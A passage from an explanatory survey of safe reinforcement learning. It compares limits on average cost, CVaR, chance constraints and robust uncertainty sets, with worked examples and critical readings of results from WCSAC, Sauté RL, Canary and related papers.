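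VaR violates the last condition. Suppose two robots independently follow policy B. At α = 0.1, each robot's VaR is zero, but the VaR of their total cost is 100 because at least one of them has a bad episode 19% of the time. CVaR meets the condition in this example. Each robot's CVaR is 100, so the CVaR of their total cost may be at most 200. Both robots have a bad episode 1% of the time. The worst 10% of outcomes therefore consists of that 1%, at a cost of 200, and another 9% at a cost of 100, which gives a CVaR of 110.

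The minimisation formula implies that CVaR always meets this condition. The excess of X + Y over ν₁ + ν₂ is never more than the excess of X over ν₁ plus the excess of Y over ν₂. Averaging both sides and choosing the ν₁ and ν₂ that minimise the formula for X and Y respectively gives the inequality.

Anyone who certifies robots one at a time can therefore add up their CVaRs to get a valid upper limit on the fleet's CVaR, which adding up VaRs does not guarantee. However, most of the research discussed here trains one agent and scores whole episodes, so there is nothing to add up. For such an agent, the better argument for CVaR is that it depends on how bad the worst episodes are.

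### Learning from the worst episodes

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor worked out how to reduce CVaR by trial and error in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015). In terms of cost, and for a cost that varies continuously, their gradient is:

∇CVaR_α(C) = E[ (C − VaR_α) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) | C ≥ VaR_α ]

The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by cost and takes the boundary of the worst fraction α as its estimate of VaR. It discards every episode below the boundary and makes the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's cost exceeds the boundary. With a batch of 100 and α = 0.1, only about ten episodes contribute to the update.

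Chow and colleagues turned CVaR into a constraint. Written for an agent that maximises return, their problem is:

max over π and ν, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ · ( ν + (1/α) · E[ (C − ν)⁺ ] − d )

This is the Lagrangian method for average cost with one more unknown, the threshold ν. It rises when more than a fraction α of episodes have costs above it and falls when fewer do, so it settles at the VaR. One version of the algorithm updates the policy only after complete episodes. The others are actor-critic methods, which can learn during an episode because one component (the critic) learns to predict future costs and rewards while another (the actor) adjusts the policy.

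Chow and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, which no small adjustment would improve. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing advertisements, where the constraint kept revenue in the bad cases above a yearly target.

Alternatively, the critic can learn the whole distribution of future cost. CVaR has no simple recursion, but the distribution does. Under a fixed policy, the future cost C(s, a) has the same distribution as c(s, a) + γ · C(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. An algorithm can train the critic on this relation and then calculate CVaR, variance or the probability of a high cost from its output.

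Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a critic with a barrier term in the objective, proportional to ln(d − risk), where d is the risk limit. The term falls towards minus infinity as the risk approaches d, which is meant to keep the agent within the limit during training too. According to the paper, CPO and two similar algorithms that aim for safety during training work only with limits on expected cost.

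### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

The best-known algorithm of this kind is Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021). It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy. SAC can learn from stored experience, so it needs fewer new and possibly dangerous episodes.

WCSAC has one network to predict the mean of future cost, Q, and another to predict its variance, V. It treats the distribution as a bell curve, for which CVaR has an exact formula:

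CVaR_α = Q + ( φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α ) · √V

The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. At α = 0.1, the estimate is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The Lagrange multiplier responds to this estimate instead of the mean.

The "worst case" here is a CVaR, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. With a limit of 15 at α = 0.1, one episode in a hundred could have a cost of 150 if all the others had zero cost. Heger's algorithm handles the literal worst case by keeping the lowest value observed.

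Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simple Safety Gym task, in which a robot starts at a random position and has to reach a fixed goal without crossing a fixed hazard. The limit was 15. They trained each algorithm three times and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes.

| Algorithm | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
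| SAC, limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC with a limit on average cost behaved almost exactly like policy B. It met its limit, but nearly all its cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, and those episodes had higher costs than the worst tenth with no constraint. WCSAC at α = 0.1 was the only version to bring the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it earned the least reward.

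It is less clear how much of the improvement came from CVaR. At α = 0.9, the formula adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, so it is nearly a limit on average cost. Yet WCSAC with this setting cut the cost of the worst tenth of episodes from 141.8 to 31.4 and earned more reward. With three training runs per algorithm, luck may explain some of the gap. WCSAC also tended to cut costs further than its limit required. At α = 0.5, the worst half of episodes had an average cost of 3.6, when the limit allowed 15.

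Assuming a bell curve is another weakness. For policy B at α = 0.1, the formula gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true figure is 100. A longer account by Yang, Simão and colleagues, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), adds a version whose critic learns the quantiles of the distribution and needs no assumption about its shape.

They compared the two critics on a toy problem about spies. Each mission brings in information and leaves traces, and a bolder approach increases both. In one variant, a spy retires after five missions unless the information has been good enough, so total costs fall into two clusters. In this variant, the bell-curve critic stayed within its limit only for α of 0.7 or more, and exceeded it by more as α fell. The quantile critic met the limit at every α they tried.

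On three Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs each, only the quantile version at α = 0.5 kept CVaR within the limit every time. In PointGoal, where the limit was 25, the worst half of its episodes had an average cost of 22.6, against 38.3 for the bell-curve version. The quantile version's return was 9.2, compared with 15.5 when the same algorithm limited only the mean. These results are encouraging, but the worst half of episodes is far more than the worst few per cent. The bell-curve version also broke a plain limit on the mean in PointGoal, with an average cost of 40.4, so the shape of the curve cannot be its only problem. Yang and colleagues suspect that it misclassified unsafe policies as safe and stopped improving. They neither prove that either version converges nor guarantee safety during training.

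Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) later tested the quantile version in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*. It earned the highest reward on their navigation tasks but exceeded the cost limits. They attribute this to the way it estimates risk, by calculating a CVaR for each state and then averaging over states.

Policy B shows how misleading such an average can be. Suppose the starting layout alone determines whether an episode goes badly, so that nine layouts in ten have a CVaR of 0 and the tenth has a CVaR of 100. The average CVaR is then 10, the same as B's mean cost, although the worst tenth of all episodes still have a cost of 100. Zhang and Weng also average CVaR over starting states, and regard this as the more cautious choice. But they compare it with the CVaR of a cost already averaged over starting states, and no single episode incurs that averaged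 cost.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

The CVaR of a whole episode has no ordinary Bellman equation, because the best action in a state can depend on what happens in episodes that never reach that state. This makes the correct calculation awkward, which is why averaging over states is tempting.

Suppose a delivery robot's road is clear in 90% of episodes, which cost nothing, and blocked in the other 10%. When the road is blocked, the robot can take a detour, which always costs 30, or a shortcut, which costs nothing nine times out of ten and 200 otherwise. The designer wants the worst tenth of episodes to cost no more than 25 on average.

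| Plan if the road is blocked | CVaR at the start (α = 0.1) | CVaR on reaching the block (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 20 | 200 |
| Detour | 30 | 30 |

At the start, the worst tenth of episodes are those in which the road is blocked. The shortcut costs 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average in those episodes, so it meets the limit, while the detour doesn't. But once the robot has reached the block, the worst tenth of the shortcut's possible outcomes all cost 200. If the robot applies the same criterion again at that point, it will switch to the detour. A robot that always does this has a CVaR of 30 measured from the start, which breaks the limit.

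This is called time inconsistency. Both answers are calculated correctly, but the first covers the worst tenth of all episodes and the second covers the worst tenth of those that reach the block. Someone responsible for thousands of deliveries would probably care about the first, and a passenger in the robot about the second.

One remedy is to fix the threshold ν at the start and add the running total of cost to the state. The agent then receives a penalty at the end of the episode for any excess over ν, and the ordinary Bellman equation applies again. With ν = 0, the robot keeps choosing the shortcut, which has an average excess of 20, compared with 30 for the detour.

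The right action can depend on the running total. With ν = 50, a robot that has incurred no cost so far should take the detour, which keeps its total under the threshold, but one that has already incurred a cost of 50 should take the shortcut, because any further cost adds to the excess over the threshold.

Chow and colleagues use this device in their actor-critic methods. It makes the problem larger, because the running total can take any value and the algorithm also has to search for ν. A neural network can easily handle one extra input, but exact methods that tabulate every state need a much larger table.

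Another remedy is to change the measure. A nested risk measure applies CVaR at every step, to the immediate cost plus the risk already calculated for the next state:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + CVaR_α[ V(s′) ] }

Building up the risk measure step by step restores a Bellman equation and makes plans consistent over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that a risk measure is time-consistent only if it is built this way.

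With the nested measure, the designer no longer has a risk figure with a plain meaning. The measure gives the shortcut a risk of 200, because it takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth, which is the worst 1% of episodes. The detour is therefore the better choice under this measure, with a risk of 30, but no plan meets the limit of 25. Over ten steps at α = 0.1, the measure can put all its weight on an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion.

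### The decomposition that failed

A third approach seemed to avoid both problems. It uses the fact that CVaR equals the highest average cost an imaginary adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, provided the probabilities still add up to one. CVaR is therefore also a worst case over models. In the robot example, the adversary multiplies the probability of a blocked road by 10, so the risk level in the blocked state becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1. At α = 1, CVaR is the plain mean, so the robot compares 20 with 30 and correctly keeps to the shortcut.

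In another paper from 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone used this idea to build a dynamic programme that adds the current risk level, instead of the running cost, to the state. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a fixed grid covers them, and one computation appeared to give the best policy for every α. Many researchers adopted the method, and several of them published arguments that it finds the optimum if the grid is fine enough.

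*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not, using a counterexample with a single decision. The example uses rewards instead of costs and sets α = 0.5, so the aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a sure reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always receives 10.

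If the agent takes the sure reward, the worst half of outcomes averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, which averages −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the dynamic programme returns 4, no matter how fine the grid is.

The error comes from the order of moves. A real agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then chooses the probabilities that hurt it most. In the dynamic programme, the agent may act after learning the adversary's choice, so it can take the gamble against one set of probabilities and the sure reward against another. At the value of 4, the two actions look equally good in the first state, but an agent that chose the gamble would actually get −14.

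Hau and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the problem because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when it is used to find the best one. Their result does not affect methods that track accumulated reward or cost. They also prove that a similar decomposition works for VaR.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) investigate the cause. They show that the programme's value is never lower than the true CVaR of the return, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this type is best at every risk level, whatever algorithm computes it. They advise choosing a risk level first and training a policy for it.

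### What the newest methods guarantee

Kim and colleagues return to tracking accumulated cost and cover a wider family of measures, called spectral risk measures. Each is a weighted average of the costs of all episodes, in which worse episodes never get less weight than better ones. CVaR is the special case that gives a weight of 1/α to every episode in the worst fraction α and zero to the rest. Other choices give increasing weight to worse episodes within the tail. In one of their navigation tasks, CVaR left the widest gap between the median episode and the 99th percentile, as expected, since it weights the whole tail equally.

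Kim and colleagues' algorithm approximates the chosen measure with a set of thresholds, each of which works like ν. An inner procedure improves the policy for given thresholds. An outer procedure keeps a probability distribution over possible thresholds and shifts it towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limits. They prove that this reaches the best policy overall, whereas earlier methods with CVaR constraints guaranteed only a local optimum. The proof assumes that the numbers of states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite and that the state includes the accumulated cost.

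In experiments with simulated vehicles and legged robots, where the constraints limited the CVaR of the worst 25% of episodes, Kim and colleagues' algorithm earned the highest reward of any method that met the constraints. They think this is likely to be because only their method guarantees optimality. That explanation is doubtful because the guarantee did not apply in these experiments, which used neural networks and left accumulated cost out of the policy's inputs to make the comparison fair.

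*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the running total by applying a risk measure to the cost of individual steps, pooled over time and over episodes, whereas the other methods apply CVaR to the total cost of an episode. The measure, an optimized certainty equivalent, generalises the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev by replacing (1/α)(C − ν)⁺ with other functions of C − ν. For a fixed threshold, the problem becomes ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with altered rewards, so any standard algorithm can serve as the inner solver.

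Lee and colleagues' Lagrangian method is exact if, for every threshold in a region around the best one, some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. They point out that Chow and colleagues did not establish such a link between their own Lagrangian and the original problem. Lee and colleagues also prove that their method converges to a nearly stationary point if the inner solver's errors are small.

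These guarantees cover risk per step, which can differ greatly from risk per episode. Like the linear programme for average cost, this method cannot distinguish an agent that flips a coin once per episode from one that flips at every step. When each step costs either 0 or 1, the CVaR of a step is the fraction of unsafe steps divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it to a value below 1 is the same as limiting average cost with a smaller budget.

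The navigation tasks in Lee and colleagues' experiments are of this kind. Their agents finished with zero cost in all four tasks, while unconstrained PPO had average costs between 38 and 207. Reward was lower in three tasks, falling at worst from 24.3 to 2.6, and higher in the fourth. These figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes, and a policy that fails in one episode out of ten would complete ten episodes without a failure about 35% of the time.

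A measure of risk per step seems better suited to their other experiments, which limit a robot's speed, because a single moment of excessive speed can cause damage that slower driving later in the episode does not undo.

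## The case for limiting the probability of failure

A spacecraft landing on Mars either survives or doesn't, and its planners mainly want to know how likely it is to survive. A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly. It suits any task where people can agree on what counts as a failure more easily than on how bad each failure is.

### Two forms of chance constraint

One form names a set of unsafe states and limits the probability of ever entering it:

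P( s_t is unsafe at some step t ) ≤ δ

Control theorists call a limit on the probability of failure during an episode a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. The same limit applied to each step separately would be much weaker. If a robot has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each of 1,000 steps, it fails in 63% of episodes.

The other form limits the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds the budget:

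P( C > d ) ≤ δ

This is the same as requiring value at risk, with α = δ, to be at most d. The first form is the special case in which each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is zero.

Setting δ to zero gives the almost-sure constraint. This can be a much bigger change than reducing δ from 2% to 1%. If very strong gusts of wind are possible, however unlikely, one can push a drone into a wall under any policy. No policy could then meet a failure limit of zero, though one might still meet a limit of one in a million. Safe test flights also can't prove that the probability of failure is zero, no matter how many there are.

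### Why engineers like probabilities

Space missions already use limits of this kind. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each rover's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014, *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*).

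People cannot make such decisions during the landing. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, but the landing took seven. Ono and colleagues therefore want spacecraft to manage risk on board. *Risk-aware Planning in Hybrid Domains* (2016), which concerns planetary rovers, describes hard bounds on the risk of mission failure as a key technology for autonomous explorers.

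The alternative to limiting the probability of failure is to give failure a large cost and minimise the average cost. Ono and colleagues object that the size of this cost is arbitrary, while the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. Control engineers have used such limits, called chance constraints, for similar reasons in heating buildings and running power grids.

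A probability of failure is also easy to audit, because the auditor only has to count failures. If a robot completes 149 independent episodes without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 2%. We cannot use the same record to bound its average cost unless we know how high the cost of an episode can be, since one episode in a thousand might have a cost of a million.

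This argument is weaker for Mars, because each rover lands only once rather than 149 times. The probability of a safe landing has to be estimated largely from a model of the descent, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model.

### The objection that failures differ

The standard objection to chance constraints, as to value at risk, is that they ignore how far a cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 26,000.

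This can also give the agent a bad incentive. Once an episode's cost has passed 25, further cost does not affect whether the constraint is met. A delivery robot that has exceeded its budget therefore has no safety incentive to drive home carefully, and if careless driving earns more reward, the best policy is to drive carelessly for the rest of the episode.

Neither problem arises if every failure is equally bad and ends the episode, as a crash does for a lander. In other cases, a designer can add more limits, such as keeping the probability of exceeding 25 below 5% and the probability of exceeding 1,000 below 0.01%. Enough limits would describe the tail in as much detail as the designer wants, but limits on rarer failures take more episodes to check. To check the 0.01% limit, the auditor would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

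### Counting unsafe steps instead

Ono and colleagues wanted to find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. This requires a constraint that adds up over time, and a joint chance constraint does not. An episode can be unsafe in both its first and second halves, so adding the probabilities of being unsafe in each half counts that episode twice.

Their solution is to accept the double counting. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one event is no more than the sum of the probabilities of all the events. Applied to the steps of an episode, it gives:

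P( unsafe at some step ) ≤ Σ P( unsafe at step t ) = E[ number of unsafe steps ]

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the probability of ever being unsafe is also at most δ. The limit on probability can therefore be replaced with an ordinary limit on expected cost, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a very small budget, δ. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one, but the new limit may rule out some policies that the original allows.

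The algorithm then assigns a penalty λ to each unsafe step and uses dynamic programming to find the best policy for that penalty. A root-finding method adjusts λ until the expected number of unsafe steps is about δ. In simulations, this typically took 10 to 30 rounds. The simulations included landings on real Martian terrain, with four million possible states at each step.

Ono and colleagues argue that the approximation introduces very little error. If failures at different steps are independent, the error is on the order of δ². For example, if the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.02, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the true probability of failure is 1.98%.

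But unsafe steps are often not independent. A robot that drives into a hazard zone may take many steps to leave it, and each of those steps counts as unsafe. The expected number of unsafe steps per episode equals the probability of failure multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode. The next table shows how this affects a limit of 2%.

| Unsafe steps in each failed episode | Expected unsafe steps if 2% of episodes fail | Failure probability allowed if expected unsafe steps must be at most 0.02 |
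|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.002% |

If each failure lasts 50 steps, a designer who would accept one failed episode in 50 gets a policy that is allowed to fail in only one episode in 2,500. The policy is safe, but it may earn much less reward because it is safer than the designer required.

If we count only the first unsafe step in each episode, the count is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of failure. When the episode ends at the first failure, no later unsafe steps can be counted anyway. Otherwise, the agent's state needs one extra bit to record whether it has already failed.

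### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The same idea works for a limit on total cost, but the agent has to remember a number instead of one bit. Let η be the budget it has left. It starts at d and changes after every step:

η_(t+1) = ( η_t − c_t ) / γ

The division by γ matters only if costs are discounted. Without discounting, a robot with a budget of 25 that incurs three costs of 10 has 15, then 5, then −5 left. Since costs are never negative, the episode stays within budget exactly when η never falls below zero.

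If the agent observes η along with the ordinary state, assigning a cost of 1 to each episode that goes over budget turns the chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint on a larger problem. The linear programmes and Lagrangian methods for average cost all apply to this problem.

Wachi and colleagues also use the remaining budget to relate the common formulations. A limit on total cost becomes a limit on each step's cost if the threshold at each step is the remaining budget. They conclude that most formulations are covered by two, which limit each step's cost either in expectation or with probability one, using thresholds that can change over time.

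The result for expected costs is of limited use because its thresholds depend on the policy. Suppose the budget is 10 over two steps. One policy incurs a cost of 10 on the first step and none on the second, while another does the reverse. Any thresholds fixed in advance that allow both policies must also allow a third that incurs 10 on each step, which is twice the budget. The almost-sure version avoids this problem if the agent observes its remaining budget, because the agent can then calculate the threshold at each step.

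Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built an algorithm on the almost-sure version. They add the remaining budget to the state. The reward is unchanged while some budget remains and becomes minus infinity once the budget is exhausted, so the best policy avoids exceeding the budget whenever possible. This makes the problem unconstrained, with an ordinary Bellman equation, so any reinforcement learning algorithm applies. One policy can also serve several budgets, since the budget is an input.

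A practical algorithm needs a finite penalty, and the choice of penalty turns out to determine the kind of constraint. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, penalise only the episodes that exceed the budget. They prove a correspondence for each of three penalties:

| Penalty on an episode that exceeds the budget | Corresponding constraint |
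|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Limit on the probability of exceeding the budget |
| Proportional to C − d | Limit on the average excess, which is closely related to CVaR |
| Infinite | Almost-sure limit |

When the agent exceeds the budget, the algorithm keeps the first penalty fixed by penalizing all the steps so far and then each later step. The total is the same no matter when the agent exceeds the budget or by how much, so the objection about severity applies in full.

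A policy that is optimal for a fixed penalty on exceeding the budget is also optimal for some limit on the probability of exceeding it, but the reverse is not always true. In the coin-flip example, the risky option earns 8 more than the safe one but always exceeds the budget. If the agent may exceed the budget in 5% of episodes, its best policy chooses the risky option 5% of the time. With a fixed penalty, the agent always chooses the risky option if the penalty is below 8 and never does if it is above 8. A designer can therefore make the agent safe enough by raising the penalty, as Jiang and colleagues prove, but may not be able to find a penalty that produces the best policy for a given δ.

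A later version of the work, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), gives a small example in which the method earns more reward than the hard constraint of Sauté RL. An agent chooses among three routes. Two of them earn 8 at a cost of 5, the third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the budget for average cost is 4. The hard constraint forces the agent to take the third route every time, for a reward of 3. With penalties, the agent takes each of the other two routes 10% of the time and earns 4 on average.

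However, this advantage comes from the rules of the example. Jiang and colleagues require every route to have a probability of at least 10%, but exempt the hard constraint from this rule. Without the rule, an agent with their penalty would also take the third route every time. Neither method finds the best policy under a limit on average cost. That policy takes one of the high-cost routes half the time and earns 5.5.

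They ran no experiments with chance constraints because, they said, there was no existing method to compare against, although Chow and colleagues had proposed one. Their experiments with average-cost limits were more convincing. On two navigation tasks with an average-cost limit of 15, their method earned the highest reward of any method that met the limit.

### What a reward can express

These constructions seem at first to contradict a theoretical result. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks.

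A task can be defined as a ranking of all possible policies, from worst to best. A reward expresses the task if ranking the policies by expected return gives the same order. This definition is demanding, but an algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it might find. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

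Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A cautious person may prefer the first, though the second earns 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that no Markovian reward can reproduce this, because the only increasing functions of the total that such a reward can express are linear.

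A chance constraint has the same difficulty. Whether a robot exceeds its budget depends on its total cost so far, and two robots in the same place can have very different totals. If the reward depends only on place and action, both robots get the same reward for the same action.

State augmentation avoids this because the proof compares only problems with the same states. If the state includes the remaining budget, the two robots are in different states, so the reward can differ between them. Similarly, a reward can express the concave function if the agent keeps track of its total reward.

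Once the remaining budget is included, the probability of failure can be written as an average, but the limit on that average still has to be a constraint. Skalse and Abate also consider an agent that must bring one quantity up to a threshold and then maximise another, which is how a constraint works. They prove that no single Markovian reward ranks policies this way, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the threshold. The proof still holds for the enlarged problem. This is why no fixed penalty produced the 5% policy in the coin-flip example.

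### Learning from failures that rarely happen

In practice, the exact conversion also gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from when the agent rarely exceeds the budget. If 2% of episodes exceed it, a batch of 100 contains two of them on average, and 13% of batches contain none. An episode that barely stays within the budget counts the same as one with zero cost.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the count of failures with a bound that every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality limits the tail of any distribution using only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their constraint follows from setting the bound on P(C > d) to at most δ:

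μ + σ · √( 1/δ − 1 ) ≤ d

At δ = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. This would be far too cautious for a bell curve, but no tighter bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation holds for every distribution. For example, policy B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so at δ = 0.1 the left-hand side is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, exactly the cost of each of B's bad episodes.

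The constraint is stricter than a CVaR limit, which is stricter than the chance constraint. It also partly addresses the objection about severity, since very costly episodes raise the standard deviation.

To estimate the standard deviation, the algorithm needs the average of C², which is not a sum of separate costs. It becomes one if the agent knows the running total y_t:

C² = Σ ( c_t² + 2 · y_t · c_t )

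For example, costs of 3 and then 4 give 9 + (16 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 49, the square of 7. Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, adds the running total to the state and otherwise follows CPO. It has a bound similar to CPO's on how far one update can overshoot the limit, but Tangri and Calliess don't discount costs in their experiments, which makes this bound infinite.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with δ = 0.02, training each algorithm 30 times. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target without crossing hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The comparison methods include CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode over budget, and CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR.

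| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs that met the 2% limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, counting failures | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, counting failures | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
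| IcyLake | CPO, counting failures | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

The figures are averages over the second half of training. Canary was the only method that met the limit in most runs on every task, and it earned less reward than the other two each time. Counting failures gave consistent but unsafe results, with 1.5 to 3 times as many episodes over budget as permitted.

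On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run ended up violating the Cantelli constraint. The constraint required the average cost to be seven standard deviations below the budget, but the median run reached only 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The runs were mostly safe anyway because the bound is so loose that Canary was in effect aiming at a much stricter target than 2%. CPO with a failure limit of 0.5% might have done as well, but Tangri and Calliess do not report such a test.

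The results show that a normal distribution can greatly underestimate the probability of exceeding the budget. With the same means and standard deviations, it would put that probability at around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The true rates were about one in 500 and one in 90.

Canary's statistical advantage also depends on most episodes having some cost. The relative error of its estimates depends on the share of episodes with any cost, whereas the error from counting failures depends on the share over budget. These shares are very different for a robot that uses battery power in every episode. But if the only cost is a rare crash, which is the kind of failure for which chance constraints make the most sense, the shares are the same and Canary has no advantage.

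### Real robots, trained on an average

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a method on physical robots. The algorithm first computes a policy update intended only to raise reward. If this update satisfies a condition designed to keep the policy safe, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, it uses the closest update that does. The method has no penalty weight to tune, and its theory covers chance constraints directly. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability any violation of the limit during training is no larger than a margin that depends on errors in the algorithm's estimates.

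In the experiments, however, the chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because failures were too rare to learn from. The robots therefore trained on an expected cost based on Boole's inequality. Each unsafe step adds almost 1 to the cost, and each safe step subtracts a tiny amount that grows with the distance from danger.

The robots were a humanoid (the Unitree G1) and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid used separate policies to walk, squat and crawl, with limits on its posture. When squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. The drone flew to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. All the policies were trained in simulators with randomised physics, then run on the real robots without further training.

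In simulation, the humanoid violated its limits much less often with the new method than with plain PPO. On squatting, the new method was safer and earned more reward than CPO, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar reward. Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty was right, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks.

These results support the training method, but they provide little evidence about guarantees on the probability of failure. The paper acknowledges that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions, and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved. Discounting alone makes one of the guarantees empty. A humanoid episode lasts 500 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99, harm near the end has little weight. The permitted failure probability was 10%. Without discounting, the guaranteed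 limit would also be 10%, but with discounting, the paper's formula guarantees only that the probability is at most about 300%.

In real flights, the drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the paper gives no failure rate for these flights. The drone was trained with a 5% limit on the probability of failure, and it would take 59 independent flights without a failure to confirm with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

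## The case for guarding against a wrong model of the world

Engineers trained the humanoid and the drone in simulators, so any failure rate, mean, or CVaR they measured during training applied only to the simulator. Policy A's excellent simulated figures therefore did not reflect the slippery real floor.

The problem can also arise without a simulator. An engineer who uses past records to estimate how often a machine jams has only a sample of its behaviour. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, pointed out that people usually calculated the best policy as if such estimates were exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates. Optimisation probably makes matters worse, because it tends to favour actions whose risks the model understates.

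### Judging a policy by its worst model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model of the environment with an uncertainty set, U, of possible models. Each model P gives the probability of every next state after every action. The robust expected cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst model in the set:

J_C(π, U) = max over P in U of E_P[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, which sees the policy and then picks the model under which the policy performs worst.

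Suppose engineers know only that policy B's bad episodes, which cost 100, have a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. B's robust expected cost is its expected cost at the worst probability in that range, 0.3, which is 30. This exceeds a robust limit of 25, although B met the ordinary limit with 15 to spare.

The limit still applies to an average, though, so B would pass if the range were 0.1 to 0.2, with a robust expected cost of 20.

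The range can come from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of the same work, builds it from counts of what happened after each action. The range includes every probability distribution under which those counts would be likely enough, and the designer chooses the threshold.

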